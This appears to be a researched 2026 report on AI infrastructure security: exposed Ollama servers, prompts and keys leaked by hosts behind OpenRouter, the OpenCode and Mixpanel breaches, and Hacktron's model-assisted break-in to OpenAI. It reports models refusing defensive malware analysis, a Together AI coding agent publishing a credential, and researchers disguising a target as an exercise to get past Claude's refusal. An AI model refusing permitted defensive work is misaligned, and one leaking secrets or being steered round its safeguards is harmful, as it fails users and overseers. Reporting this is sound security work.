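In 2026 several security companies published counts of exposed AI servers. *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the work of SentinelOne and Censys. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN, and Cornelißen reports one by Rapid7. Intruder described its own scan in an article on The Hacker News.

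| Company | Published in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys | January | Ollama hosts | 175,000 |
| Cyera | May | Ollama servers on the internet (estimate) | about 300,000 |
| Intruder | May | Ollama servers that listed a connected model | over 5,200 |
| Mysterium VPN | September | exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | November | open Ollama servers, scanned on 10 November | 7,675 |

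The range is too wide to show whether the number of open servers rose or fell during the year. Intruder started from public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption, so it would have missed many servers without one. It then sent "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model, and about 1,600 (31%) answered. The others may have required a login or failed to run the model, so finding a server on the internet doesn't prove that a stranger can use it.

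None of these figures is a count of servers with the memory flaw. Cyera's 300,000, often quoted as the number potentially affected, would include any servers that had already installed version 0.17.1. Cyera also writes that Ollama accepts connections from the whole network by default, which contradicts both Ollama's documentation and the catalogue's record. Cyera may have meant container installations, which operators often open to the network.

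The companies also have a commercial interest in these findings. Cyera ends its advisory by describing its data-security products, which it says do not yet support Ollama. Intruder contributed its article as a commercial partner of the site that published it, and the article recommends Intruder's scanner. Mysterium, which found that only 2% of the endpoints it counted had a login at the web level, sells a VPN service. The counts could still be accurate, but each company benefits from a broad definition of "exposed".

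Intruder found that 518 of the models on the servers it scanned were connections to well-known commercial models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This makes open servers more attractive to outsiders, who may be spending the owner's money when they use these models. Cyera's test shows that recent messages can leak from an unpatched server's memory. Intruder saw no immediate risk to conversations because Ollama does not store messages, but this is true only of disk storage.

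### Scans, attempted attacks and thefts

GreyNoise, which sells information about internet attacks, counted 91,403 "attack sessions" against its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Most did no damage. Two internet addresses accounted for 80,469 of the sessions (88%) in eleven days, sending short test prompts such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, apparently to find out which model would reply. GreyNoise thinks the prompts were meant to find misconfigured proxies that would give free access to commercial models. It blames a professional attacker, partly because both addresses had previously been used to exploit known software flaws.

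A smaller campaign went beyond asking questions and tried to make the decoys contact outside addresses, partly by misusing Ollama's function for downloading models. GreyNoise thought that security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind these attempted attacks. The 91,403 sessions are evidence of interest in Ollama servers but not of theft, because the decoys held no customer data to steal.

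Rapid7 read the lists of models on the 7,675 real servers it found and saw signs of outside interference on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, a model had a name that looked like a marker, such as "zzvitals-beacon", and some of these names included the server's own internet address. On 1,817, a model had come from a bare numerical address instead of a normal model library, which resembles the smaller campaign that GreyNoise saw. At least 699 servers must have had both signs, since the two figures add up to more than 4,209.

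These traces are better evidence than a scan because somebody had changed the list of models on each server. But Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* makes clear that Rapid7 inferred from the models' names that the changes were unauthorised. An owner might have added some of the models, and a researcher could have left a marker without taking anything.

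There is stronger evidence that criminals use other people's servers. The Hacker News reports that Pillar Security investigated a group that searched for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers, and resold access at a discount. The group took computing power and use of the models, which requires none of the software flaws described above.

Confirmed theft through those flaws is harder to find. The US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the Ollama flaw on 4 May 2026 or of the vLLM flaw on 3 February, but it made each assessment within a day of the flaw's entry in the catalogue, so neither covers later attacks. Cyera demonstrated the Ollama leak only on its own server. Echo points out that an attacker could use the leak without causing a crash or an error message, so a company might never have noticed an attack on its server.

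The weights are often the least valuable thing on these servers, since anyone can download an open model for free. A company with a fine-tuned model has more to lose, because an attacker could use Ollama's publishing function to send a copy elsewhere without logging in. Passwords and keys are a more urgent concern. Installing version 0.17.1 does not cancel a key that an intruder has already copied, so Cyera and Echo both advise operators whose servers were reachable from the internet to replace their passwords and keys, even if they find no sign of an intruder.

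## Keys and prompts held by resellers and tool makers

Companies that don't run their own inference servers send their prompts to someone who does, often through several other firms. On 19 November 2026 the security company Dragos published an experiment that tested what happens to prompts along the way. Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, had sent nearly two million prompts, each containing a traceable secret, and strangers tried to use some of the secrets within hours.

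### Who can read the prompt and who holds the key

Suppose a programmer at the insurance company asks a coding tool to fix a bug in the claims software. The tool sends the question and some of the company's code to a router, a service that forwards requests to other companies. The router picks a hosting company, which runs the model. If the model is open, its developer may not be involved at all.

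OpenRouter, a large router, offers more than 400 models from over 80 hosts through one API, according to 一色 in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*. Unless the customer names a host, OpenRouter chooses one by price and availability, so the insurer's code may go to different companies on different days. 一色 calculated from OpenRouter's published figures that it handled about 115 trillion tokens in the week to 6 September 2026, roughly 23 times as many as a year earlier.

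| Company | Can it read the prompt? | Which keys does it usually have? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | Yes, if prompts pass through its servers | The customer's keys, if the customer saves them there |
| Router or reseller | Yes | The customer's router key, and its own keys to the hosts |
| Hosting company | Yes | The router's key |
| Model developer | Only if it runs the model or receives forwarded requests | The key of whichever company contacts it |

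Encryption protects the prompt only as it travels between these companies, because each one decrypts it, as IT之家's *近 200 万条请求揭开 AI 隐私漏洞* points out. Keys usually reach fewer of them. A dishonest host could read the insurer's code, including any password the programmer had left in it, but would not normally see the insurer's router key.

Customers can also add another intermediary themselves. Cloudflare's *OpenRouter* explains how to put Cloudflare's gateway in front of the router to monitor and control requests. The customer's program then sends both the prompt and the router key to Cloudflare first.

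It isn't always clear who has a key. In a listing for Slack's *LangSmith Fleet*, an AI tool, the makers state that they do not store customers' model keys, but then explain that customers put those keys in the tool's general store for secrets.

### A different secret in every prompt

Moore's secrets were web links, internet names, links to private code and login details, including keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). No legitimate program had any reason to use this bait, which researchers call canary tokens. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes using the same technique on decoy servers, with AWS keys that set off an alert when a thief tries them.

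Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises Ars Technica's report. If somebody later used a secret, Moore could therefore look up the request it came from and the route he had chosen for it.

That still left several companies that might have leaked it. To separate them, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. Here is an invented example:

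| Reseller | Host | Did anyone use the secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | yes |
| A | Y | yes |
| B | X | no |
| B | Y | no |

The leak occurs with reseller A regardless of which host runs the model. If secrets sent through host X had leaked with both resellers, the host would have been the suspect.

The comparison needs many requests because a thief may not try every key. If thieves try one stolen key in 20, ten requests through a leaky route have about a 60% chance of setting off no alarm. With 100 requests, that chance falls to 0.6%.

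### Stolen keys and rejected requests

Dragos found signs that intruders had compromised at least three hosting companies. In the most serious case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The intruders tested some of the keys within hours and later used them to send AWS tens of thousands of requests.

The thieves looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on models in Amazon's Bedrock service, and added their own users so they could return. They acted as though the keys belonged to a real company.

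The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. Moore took this as evidence that the thieves were copying requests at the point where they entered the host's systems. An intruder there could read prompts even if the host never saved them.

Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July and that strangers were still using planted keys and links in November. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thought the intruders had almost certainly copied those requests too.

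Some resellers could view and keep customers' prompts using their ordinary logging tools. Moore concluded that some of them had passed this data to people who then used the planted credentials.

### What happened to requests marked "do not keep"

Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI offers to approved customers, is also a label that OpenRouter gives to hosts that promise not to store requests.

Between July and October, a Chinese laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. The marking certainly didn't protect those requests, but the higher share doesn't prove that it made the links more likely to be opened, since marked requests may have taken different routes.

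Moore later told Reuters that the laboratory was MiniMax. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Standard as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the links two to three days after he sent them. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently, so the cause lay in MiniMax's service rather than in the models.

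One link appeared weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link, probably the same one, that someone opened from China after 24 days.

The link scraping seemed to stop on 22 October. Dragos then saw attempts to download private collections of code that its requests to MiniMax had mentioned. It could not tell who made the attempts or whether any succeeded.

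MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages that arrived through other service providers and opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the activity. It also said it had found no evidence in the requests it examined that conversations had reached third parties.

Security software often opens links, and a scanner would explain the regular visits from Singapore. But MiniMax said it stored part of the customer's message. Many file-sharing services let anyone with a private link open the document, so storing only the link can expose as much as storing the conversation. A scanner also doesn't explain the Feishu chat. An engineer might have pasted the link there while investigating it, but MiniMax did not address the chat or the attempted downloads in its public statement.

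According to Moore, the general problem is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". If the insurer asks a router not to let anyone store its prompts, the router can choose a host that has promised not to store them. But if that host forwards the request to a company that made no such promise, the insurer's instruction may have no effect there.

ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, interprets OpenRouter's privacy policy as disclaiming responsibility for how model hosts handle personal data in prompts. According to ConductAtlas, a July 2026 update disclosed that a host may train models on a customer's inputs unless the customer selects a host that commits not to.

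### Three hosts and three explanations

OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected and took the Zero Data Retention label off 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three hosts as Together AI, Phala and Novita, as does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*. Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. All three companies disclosed failures of their own.

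Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts for testing and stored them in a private area on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) writes in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then put a credential for that area into one of the company's public GitHub projects. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the samples, which came mainly from four days in June and July, and tested secrets found in them.

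Those samples contained five of Dragos's planted credentials. This can't explain the case in which thieves took a couple of hundred keys, so those keys must have come from another host.

An attacker took over a Phala server that processed OpenRouter customers' requests to a DeepSeek model. Phala dated the intrusion to 21 and 22 October but said it might have lasted until 8 November. The attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected machines.

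Phala sells confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. When OLLM (2025), which resells access to AI models, announced a partnership with Phala, it promised that prompts and answers would stay encrypted during processing. It is unclear whether the server attacked in October had this protection.

A breach at another such host, NEAR AI, shows why confidential computing might not have helped. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the inference software on NEAR AI's servers, and on 8 November could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as one server processed them. The hardware keeps the machine's operator out, but the model must work on readable text, and SGLang handles that text inside the protected area. Confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside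 the environment", NEAR AI said, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

The NEAR AI attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and two customers' API keys were in logs. NEAR AI revoked those keys and fixed SGLang on all its inference servers. It found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats or users' uploaded files.

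Novita reported a routing mistake, not a break-in. From 28 May to 11 November, Novita sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API, so prompts from customers who had chosen Novita to run the model went to MiniMax. The hosts that OpenRouter removed may therefore not be the three at which Dragos saw signs of a break-in.

Atlas Cloud, an American provider, had deliberately forwarded requests to MiniMax. It picked MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that nobody would process its customers' data in China. But a data centre's location doesn't determine which of its owner's employees can see the data. Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests, withdrew its models from OpenRouter during security tests, and told customers of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed. Atlas Cloud and MiniMax agreed that the links leaked after leaving Atlas Cloud's systems.

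### How much a planted secret can prove

When somebody else uses a canary key, that is very strong evidence that the key left its intended route, because nobody could guess it and Moore used it only once. The evidence about who took it is much weaker, because an internet address in Singapore or Beijing shows only the location of a connection, which may belong to a cloud company or an intruder's relay. Dragos noticed unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but could not establish that anyone had opened them from Russia.

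The kind of secret also affects how clearly its use points to an intruder. Someone who adds a user to an AWS account is an intruder, but a thief, an employee or an automatic scanner might open a link, and the scanner could do so without having read anything.

Hosts where no canary raised an alarm are not necessarily secure. A thief who wants source code or business plans could copy every prompt without using a key. Others might recognise the bait or save the keys for later, and people opened some of Moore's links months after he had sent them.

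The results also can't be turned into a rate. A couple of hundred stolen keys out of nearly two million requests is about one in 10,000, but only some requests contained AWS keys, and Moore spread them over many routes. Customers of a compromised host faced a far higher risk than that, and customers of other hosts may have faced none.

### The keys in OpenCode's Console

Intruders can find keys more easily at a company that stores them. OpenCode is an open-source coding tool whose makers also run Console, a web service that lets teams share access to AI models. An administrator saves the team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which uses it to send everyone's requests. Individual programmers never see the key.

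This protects the key from careless colleagues but makes Console a good target for attackers. Console has to send the provider the actual key, so it can't store only a one-way hash, as a website can with passwords it only needs to check. It must keep the key in a form it can recover, and an intruder who gains enough access may be able to recover it too.

On 16 October 2026 attackers got into an old Console system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode has not disclosed how they got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). On 17 October OpenCode emailed the affected customers, 1.4% of Console users, to warn that keys saved in their workspaces might be exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that all of these customers had linked an outside provider.

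OpenCode's chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but most of them may never have used Console, so the percentage can't be converted into a number of people. The coding tool itself was unaffected.

Developers soon reported unauthorised charges. Some lost hundreds of dollars and several lost more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises TechCrunch's report. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and returned the credits the attackers had used. OpenCode said it was still arranging other refunds.

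Dax Raad, a co-founder of the company behind OpenCode, said the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours. His team used AI agents to investigate, but the models began refusing to analyse malicious code because it triggered their safety filters. OpenCode then gained access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, whose models refuse this kind of defensive work less often.

No report suggests that the stolen keys opened unreleased models, as the one that KrebsOnSecurity traced to an xAI employee did.

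### Was it a distillation attack?

OpenCode described the breach as part of "a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain how it knew. Some experts TechCrunch consulted doubted that description because nobody had shown that the attackers used the keys for distillation.

The idea is plausible. A company that wants millions of answers from Claude or GPT to train its own model has to avoid the provider's limits and bans, and stolen keys would let it spread its requests across many real customers' accounts. Anthropic had reported in September that Moonshot relayed requests through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Keys from Console would serve the same purpose and bill someone else for the requests.

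But large bills show only that someone used the keys heavily. The thieves could have run up similar charges by reselling access cheaply, as the group that Pillar Security investigated did with open servers, or by using the models for their own work.

The prompts would be better evidence, because a distiller tends to send huge numbers of systematic questions across many subjects, while people who buy stolen access send whatever they need. The providers may have this information in their logs, but OpenCode's public statements don't include anything like it. For now the sceptics have the better case, though they have shown only that the claim lacks evidence.

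### Mixpanel's list of OpenAI customers

A supplier that holds no prompts or keys can also lose customers' data. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Confirms Mixpanel Breach Exposed Names, Emails Of Some API Users* reports that an intruder copied some of the analytics data from Mixpanel in November 2025, and that Mixpanel had detected a phishing attack by text message.

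The exposed data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. Shrivastava (2025) reports in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* that it did not include prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details, so customers didn't need to replace their keys. The remaining danger was phishing, because someone who knows a developer's name and account identifier can pose as OpenAI and write a convincing message asking for the key.

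OpenAI first described the affected people as API users. On 19 December, it clarified in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had notified everyone affected, including these users.

### What a provider can do about another company's failure

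OpenAI had the most control in the Mixpanel case because it decided what data to send. It could have replaced names and email addresses with random codes, though this would have made the analysis somewhat less useful. Afterwards, it stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security checks of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

A provider has less control over a key that its customer gives to another company. If the key is stolen, the provider can cancel it once it learns of the theft, and spending limits and narrower permissions can reduce the damage before then. But cancelling the key stops the customer's programs until someone installs a new key. A thief is also harder to spot if the customer's requests normally arrive from the tool maker's servers.

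Anthropic has the least control over copied prompts. If a reseller logs an insurer's request before passing it to Anthropic, Anthropic can't delete the reseller's copy and may not know that it exists. Anthropic could refuse to deal with resellers that mishandle data, if somebody reports them. The developer of an open model can't do that, because a host doesn't need the developer's permission to run the weights.

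Routers are in a stronger position because they choose where requests go. OpenRouter could remove three hosts at once. It now permanently uses Dragos's planted secrets to test whether hosts forward or leak requests, and it requires hosts to pass a check before an endpoint regains its Zero Data Retention label. A host that copies prompts without using anything in them could still pass.

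## How the flaws were found, reported and repaired

Outsiders found most of the flaws. OpenRouter, for example, learned that hosts were leaking its customers' prompts because a researcher at another company had planted secrets to catch thieves. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a small security company got into an OpenAI employee's account and used it to reach OpenAI's private code. The table lists the main cases in order of publication, with blanks where no name or date is public.

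| Case | Found by | Reported | Repaired | Published | Exposed | Evidence of misuse | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of OpenAI's models | Carlini and colleagues | December 2023 | 3 March 2024 | March 2024 | width, scrambled last layer | none known | narrowed a feature |
| Uploads to Hugging Face | Wiz | | | 4 April 2024 | cluster secrets, customers' applications | none reported | separated systems further |
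| Replicate's queue | Wiz | January 2024 | 2 and 20 February 2024 | 23 May 2024 | prompts and answers | none found | removed privileges, encrypted traffic |
| Shared prompt caches | Gu and colleagues | October 2024 | | 2025 | whether someone had sent a text | none known | separated caches |
| xAI key | GitGuardian, Caturegli | 2 March 2025 | | 1 May 2025 | at least 60 private models | unknown | took down the file |
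| Misdirected Vertex AI answers | Google | | 26–28 September 2025 | 21 October 2025 | other customers' answers | no attacker needed | corrected the fault |
| Packet sizes | McDonald and Bar Or | from June 2025 | August–October 2025 | 2025 | topic of a chat | none known | disguised the sizes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | a Discord group | | | 21 April 2026 | use of an unreleased model | two weeks of use or more | not disclosed |
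| Ollama's memory | Cyera | | 25 February 2026 | May 2026 | prompts, keys | none recorded by 4 May | added size checks |
| Hidden reasoning | Green; Panfilov and colleagues | by 29 May; by 10 August 2026 | August 2026 | 29 May; 10 August 2026 | reasoning, passwords | attempts, according to OpenAI and Anthropic | tied blocks to their context |
| METR's stolen key | METR | | | August 2026 | use of public models | about $600,000 of usage | replaced the keys |
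| OpenAI accounts | Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | 25 July 2026 | 17 September 2026 | accounts and linked services | none reported | narrowed permissions |
| OpenCode Console | | | | 17 October 2026 | customers' keys | unauthorised charges | blocked the keys |
| Compacted reasoning | Xint | | 23 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | reasoning | none reported | not described |
| Hosts behind OpenRouter | Dragos | | | 19 November 2026 | prompts and keys | use of planted keys | removed hosts |

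The clearest misuse occurred in the Mythos, METR, OpenCode and OpenRouter cases, where people used a key or permission meant for somebody else. This pattern may partly reflect what companies notice. A stolen key produces a bill or a log entry under the wrong name, while someone who times replies to learn about a cache sends requests that look like any other customer's.

Repairs took from hours to months. OpenAI closed its side of the Hacktron flaw in about 14 hours, and Replicate removed its containers' unnecessary network privileges in just over two weeks. Neither change seems to have removed anything customers used. OpenAI took up to three months to restrict log probabilities and logit bias, which customers had built into their programs. xAI's repair was delayed because the first warning went to the employee who had leaked the key.

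### Why a repaired fault can return

A report of a flaw usually includes a demonstration, and the easiest way to test a repair is to run the demonstration again. If the demonstration no longer works, the company can close the report. But it tests only one way to exploit the flaw, and an attacker may find another.

Several problems remained after the first fix or report. After OpenAI stopped logit bias from changing the reported log probabilities, attackers could still recover the same scores with more queries. OpenAI's new checks on reasoning blocks did not cover compaction. Replicate blocked the connection Wiz had first used to reach its queue, but Wiz got back in with a password. In 2026, Unit 42 found that a model's service account on Vertex AI could still read a customer's other models, two years after showing how to abuse that access. Ollama checked the declared position and size of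 each block of weights, but later had to repair another place where it used a size from the file without checking it.

Removing a feature can prevent this, but honest customers lose it too, as happened when Google blocked media addresses inside a protected perimeter. Narrowing a feature, as OpenAI did with logit bias, keeps more of it usable, but the company has to judge which part is dangerous.

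A redesign changes the condition that made the attack possible, but it often takes longer, so a company might start with a quicker fix. Google first made the storage names used by its Vertex AI upload library unguessable, 26 days after Unit 42's report. This protected customers while Google worked on the better repair, an ownership check, which took another 15 days.

### From a forum picture to OpenAI's code

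OpenAI's community forum runs on Discourse, software that another company makes and hosts, and people can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. Hacktron had been researching AI companies for a few months, and its team suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this sign-in system to reach other OpenAI services. To test this, the team first had to break into the forum.

On 23 July 2026 they began examining how Discourse processes uploaded pictures. Discourse passed some formats to a conversion program that relied on libheif, an open-source image library. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the installed copy and found that it lacked some security fixes. The library's developers had corrected the faulty code the year before but had not called the change a security fix, and the flaw had no CVE number. Hacktron thinks this may be why Debian, the Linux distribution that supplied Discourse's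 copy of the library, had not passed on the correction. Hacktron's *Advisories* notes that the original report credits a researcher called Hikai with discovering the flaw.

Exploiting it was harder because the server placed data at random addresses in memory, the same protection that vLLM's leaky error message had weakened. On 24 July, Opus 4.8 wrote a working attack with this protection switched off, but it failed in several sessions with the protection on.

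Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. Hacktron reports that the new model produced a working attack on a local Mac within three hours and then adapted it to Discourse's setup. By six the next morning, the attack worked on the team's own copy of the software. The researchers left the model running against their own test forum on Discourse's cloud, and by ten it had broken in. They then used the resulting attack program on OpenAI's forum.

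Once the researchers controlled the forum, they found they could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of its active members without those members doing anything. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, and a few hours later took over the account of an employee who had linked Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. They told Codex to open a pull request, a proposal to change the code, and then stopped. They say the request was harmless and that they did not read any internal code. The whole sequence took less than 72 hours.

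A malicious intruder could also have reached any other service that forum members had connected to their accounts, such as Slack or email. Hacktron does not claim to have reached any model's weights, but internal code and messages can reveal a good deal about unreleased models.

OpenAI confirmed its repair about seven hours after the researchers stopped testing. Mediafax's *Cercetători în securitate au demonstrat, folosind Claude, cum pot ajunge la codul* reports that OpenAI reduced the access granted by its sign-in tokens, the digital passes issued after someone signs in, and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. According to Hacktron, an intruder in any service that used the OpenAI sign-in could have gained the same access, so repairing only the forum's Discourse software would have left OpenAI's fault in place.

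Discourse replied to Hacktron's report on the Sunday and had a fix ready by Monday. It rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026). It also began processing images in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what an attacker can reach. The sandbox will probably be useful again, because Hacktron also lists a critical flaw in newer versions of libheif.

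### How much faster AI makes the work

Hacktron gave the same problem to two successive models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, within about a day, and only Opus 5 solved it. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it comes from only one problem. Opus 5 may also have benefited from what the researchers learned while Opus 4.8 was failing.

The researchers used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on security work than the one ordinary customers get, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. This version still refused to write attacks on remote servers, so they disguised their test forum as a security exercise.

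The 72 hours exclude months of preparation, during which people studied OpenAI's systems and formed the theory that led them to the forum. Hacktron says the human work took "just a few hours" but adds that skilled guidance remained important. The team was very skilled, and a beginner with the same model might not have got far. Hacktron's *Harsh Jaiswal*, a profile of the research leader, dates his bug hunting to 2016 and lists rewards of $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for flaws that let an outsider run programs on their servers.

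The forum attack was part of a two-month campaign that also targeted Slack, Meta and others. Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI usage for the whole campaign, not counting three researchers' time. The team sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors, but it knew of only one target, Shopify, that had noticed. If the others did not notice, many companies would have had little warning of a criminal doing the same.

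Hacktron had an interest in making the story dramatic because it offers security help to companies. Its list of media coverage, *メディア*, includes about 30 reports, talks and announcements from the first six days. OpenAI later made Hacktron a partner. Zhang explains in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron's researchers will test OpenAI's connections with outside services and get broader access to its models through a programme called Daybreak Red. CyberScoop describes a model in that programme that is less likely to refuse security tasks.

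The break-in is well supported, because OpenAI acknowledged being partly at fault and had no reason to exaggerate what happened. The model's share of the work is less certain, because the evidence for it comes mainly from Hacktron.

AI models also helped build attacks in other 2026 cases, with different limits. In an earlier test, a Hacktron researcher used a Claude Opus model to attack an outdated browser engine. The model lost track of its work, guessed at details and needed constant correction, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Another company, A Security, found flaws in the video-calling program Zoom and wrote working attacks within 24 hours, using fewer than 20 prompts to publicly available models. SC Media's *Zoom vulnerabilities could enable RCE against meeting participants* adds that one of these attacks still needed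 a leaked memory address to get past the protection that had stopped Opus 4.8 at Discourse.

The models may make the most difference for flaws that developers have already fixed quietly. Developers often fix a bug in public code without calling it a security problem, and some users stay on the old version because they see no urgency. A member of OpenAI's Codex Security team and a colleague reported such a flaw in Brotli, a Google compression library. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* explains that a Google engineer added a fix in February 2026, but Google did not include it in an official release until October. For about eight months, anyone who understood the change could have used it as a guide to attacking older copies. Recognizing the flaw from such a change once required an expert who happened to read it. Opus 4.8 found the same kind of gap at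 Discourse when the researchers asked it to check one library.

Faster discovery also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret for long. On 19 August 2026, Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and its own tool to help find a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. PHP's developers planned to release the repair on 22 October, 64 days later, according to material Willison reproduced. The plan leaked, and they brought the release forward a day. Calif, the firm that advises METR, had also reported some of the flaws and mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which helped others write their own attacks.

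Defenders can use the same models. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that in an earlier security drive, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to find and fix flaws, and that they used Codex to reproduce problems and draft repairs. Using models this way should help a model API more than software such as Ollama, because an API provider can repair its own servers for every customer at once. Each Ollama user has to install the new version, and an attacker can keep looking for those who haven't.

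### What the bounties pay for

Hacktron received $6,500 for its work on OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards, and it now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with every bonus. OpenAI also promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days if the new rates were higher. Hacktron's award came too early for that, but Xint's $6,000 for the compaction flaw may have qualified.

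These rewards are for security flaws. OpenAI's separate safety bounty accepts outputs that reveal hidden reasoning but excludes jailbreaks and flaws that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). An attack that uses planted text to hijack an AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that reports must describe a consistently reproducible problem and give clear steps to repair it. This requirement suits ordinary software better than language models, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. For example, OpenAI could not reproduce what Green reported about hidden reasoning. The requirement keeps out false alarms, but it may also lead a company to reject the first sign of a real design error.

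False alarms are a problem because a model can invent details that look private. *URGENT*, a write-up on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, describes how a ChatGPT user received detailed information that had not come from his own account or files. The programme rated his report critical and paid him $2,000, so its reviewers evidently took it seriously.

Google opened a bug bounty program for its AI products in October 2025, with base rewards of up to $20,000. The program excludes jailbreaks, as Anthropic's does. If an outsider gets a model to repeat protected text, the company may therefore treat the report as a jailbreak unless the outsider shows that a flaw in the surrounding system made this possible.

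### Legal protection and gaps between companies

Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, but a company can make that promise only for its own systems and legal claims. It can't authorise anyone to break into a supplier's server or stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, which gives some reassurance but doesn't change the law.

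Some of Hacktron's work was outside OpenAI's bounty, which explicitly excluded the Discourse-hosted forum. OpenAI stressed that it paid the $6,500 for the flaw on its own side and not for "the actions against Discourse". The team also took over a real employee's account after sending its report. This proved that the flaw reached internal code, but it went further than many disclosure policies allow. Another company might have responded less generously, so the outcome is not a reliable guide to what researchers are permitted to do.

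A provider has good reason to exclude systems it doesn't own from security testing. But attackers ignore these exclusions, and the most useful research may involve the connection between two companies. In autumn 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in third-party products, according to the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's partnership with Hacktron lets one team work on these connections by agreement. Other outsiders still need to find a contact at each company, and almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn AI companies about leaked secrets got no answer or never arrived.

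Customers often hear about a repair only from the person who found the flaw. Discourse published an advisory, CVE-2026-32882, telling people who run their own forums what to update. OpenAI's policy excludes server-side misconfigurations from CVE numbering, and the public learned of its sign-in fault in September from Hacktron and the press. Most users had nothing to install, but they might still have wanted to know that someone could have got into their accounts. Google Cloud did publish a bulletin about its misdirected answers.

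### When a company must report an incident

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

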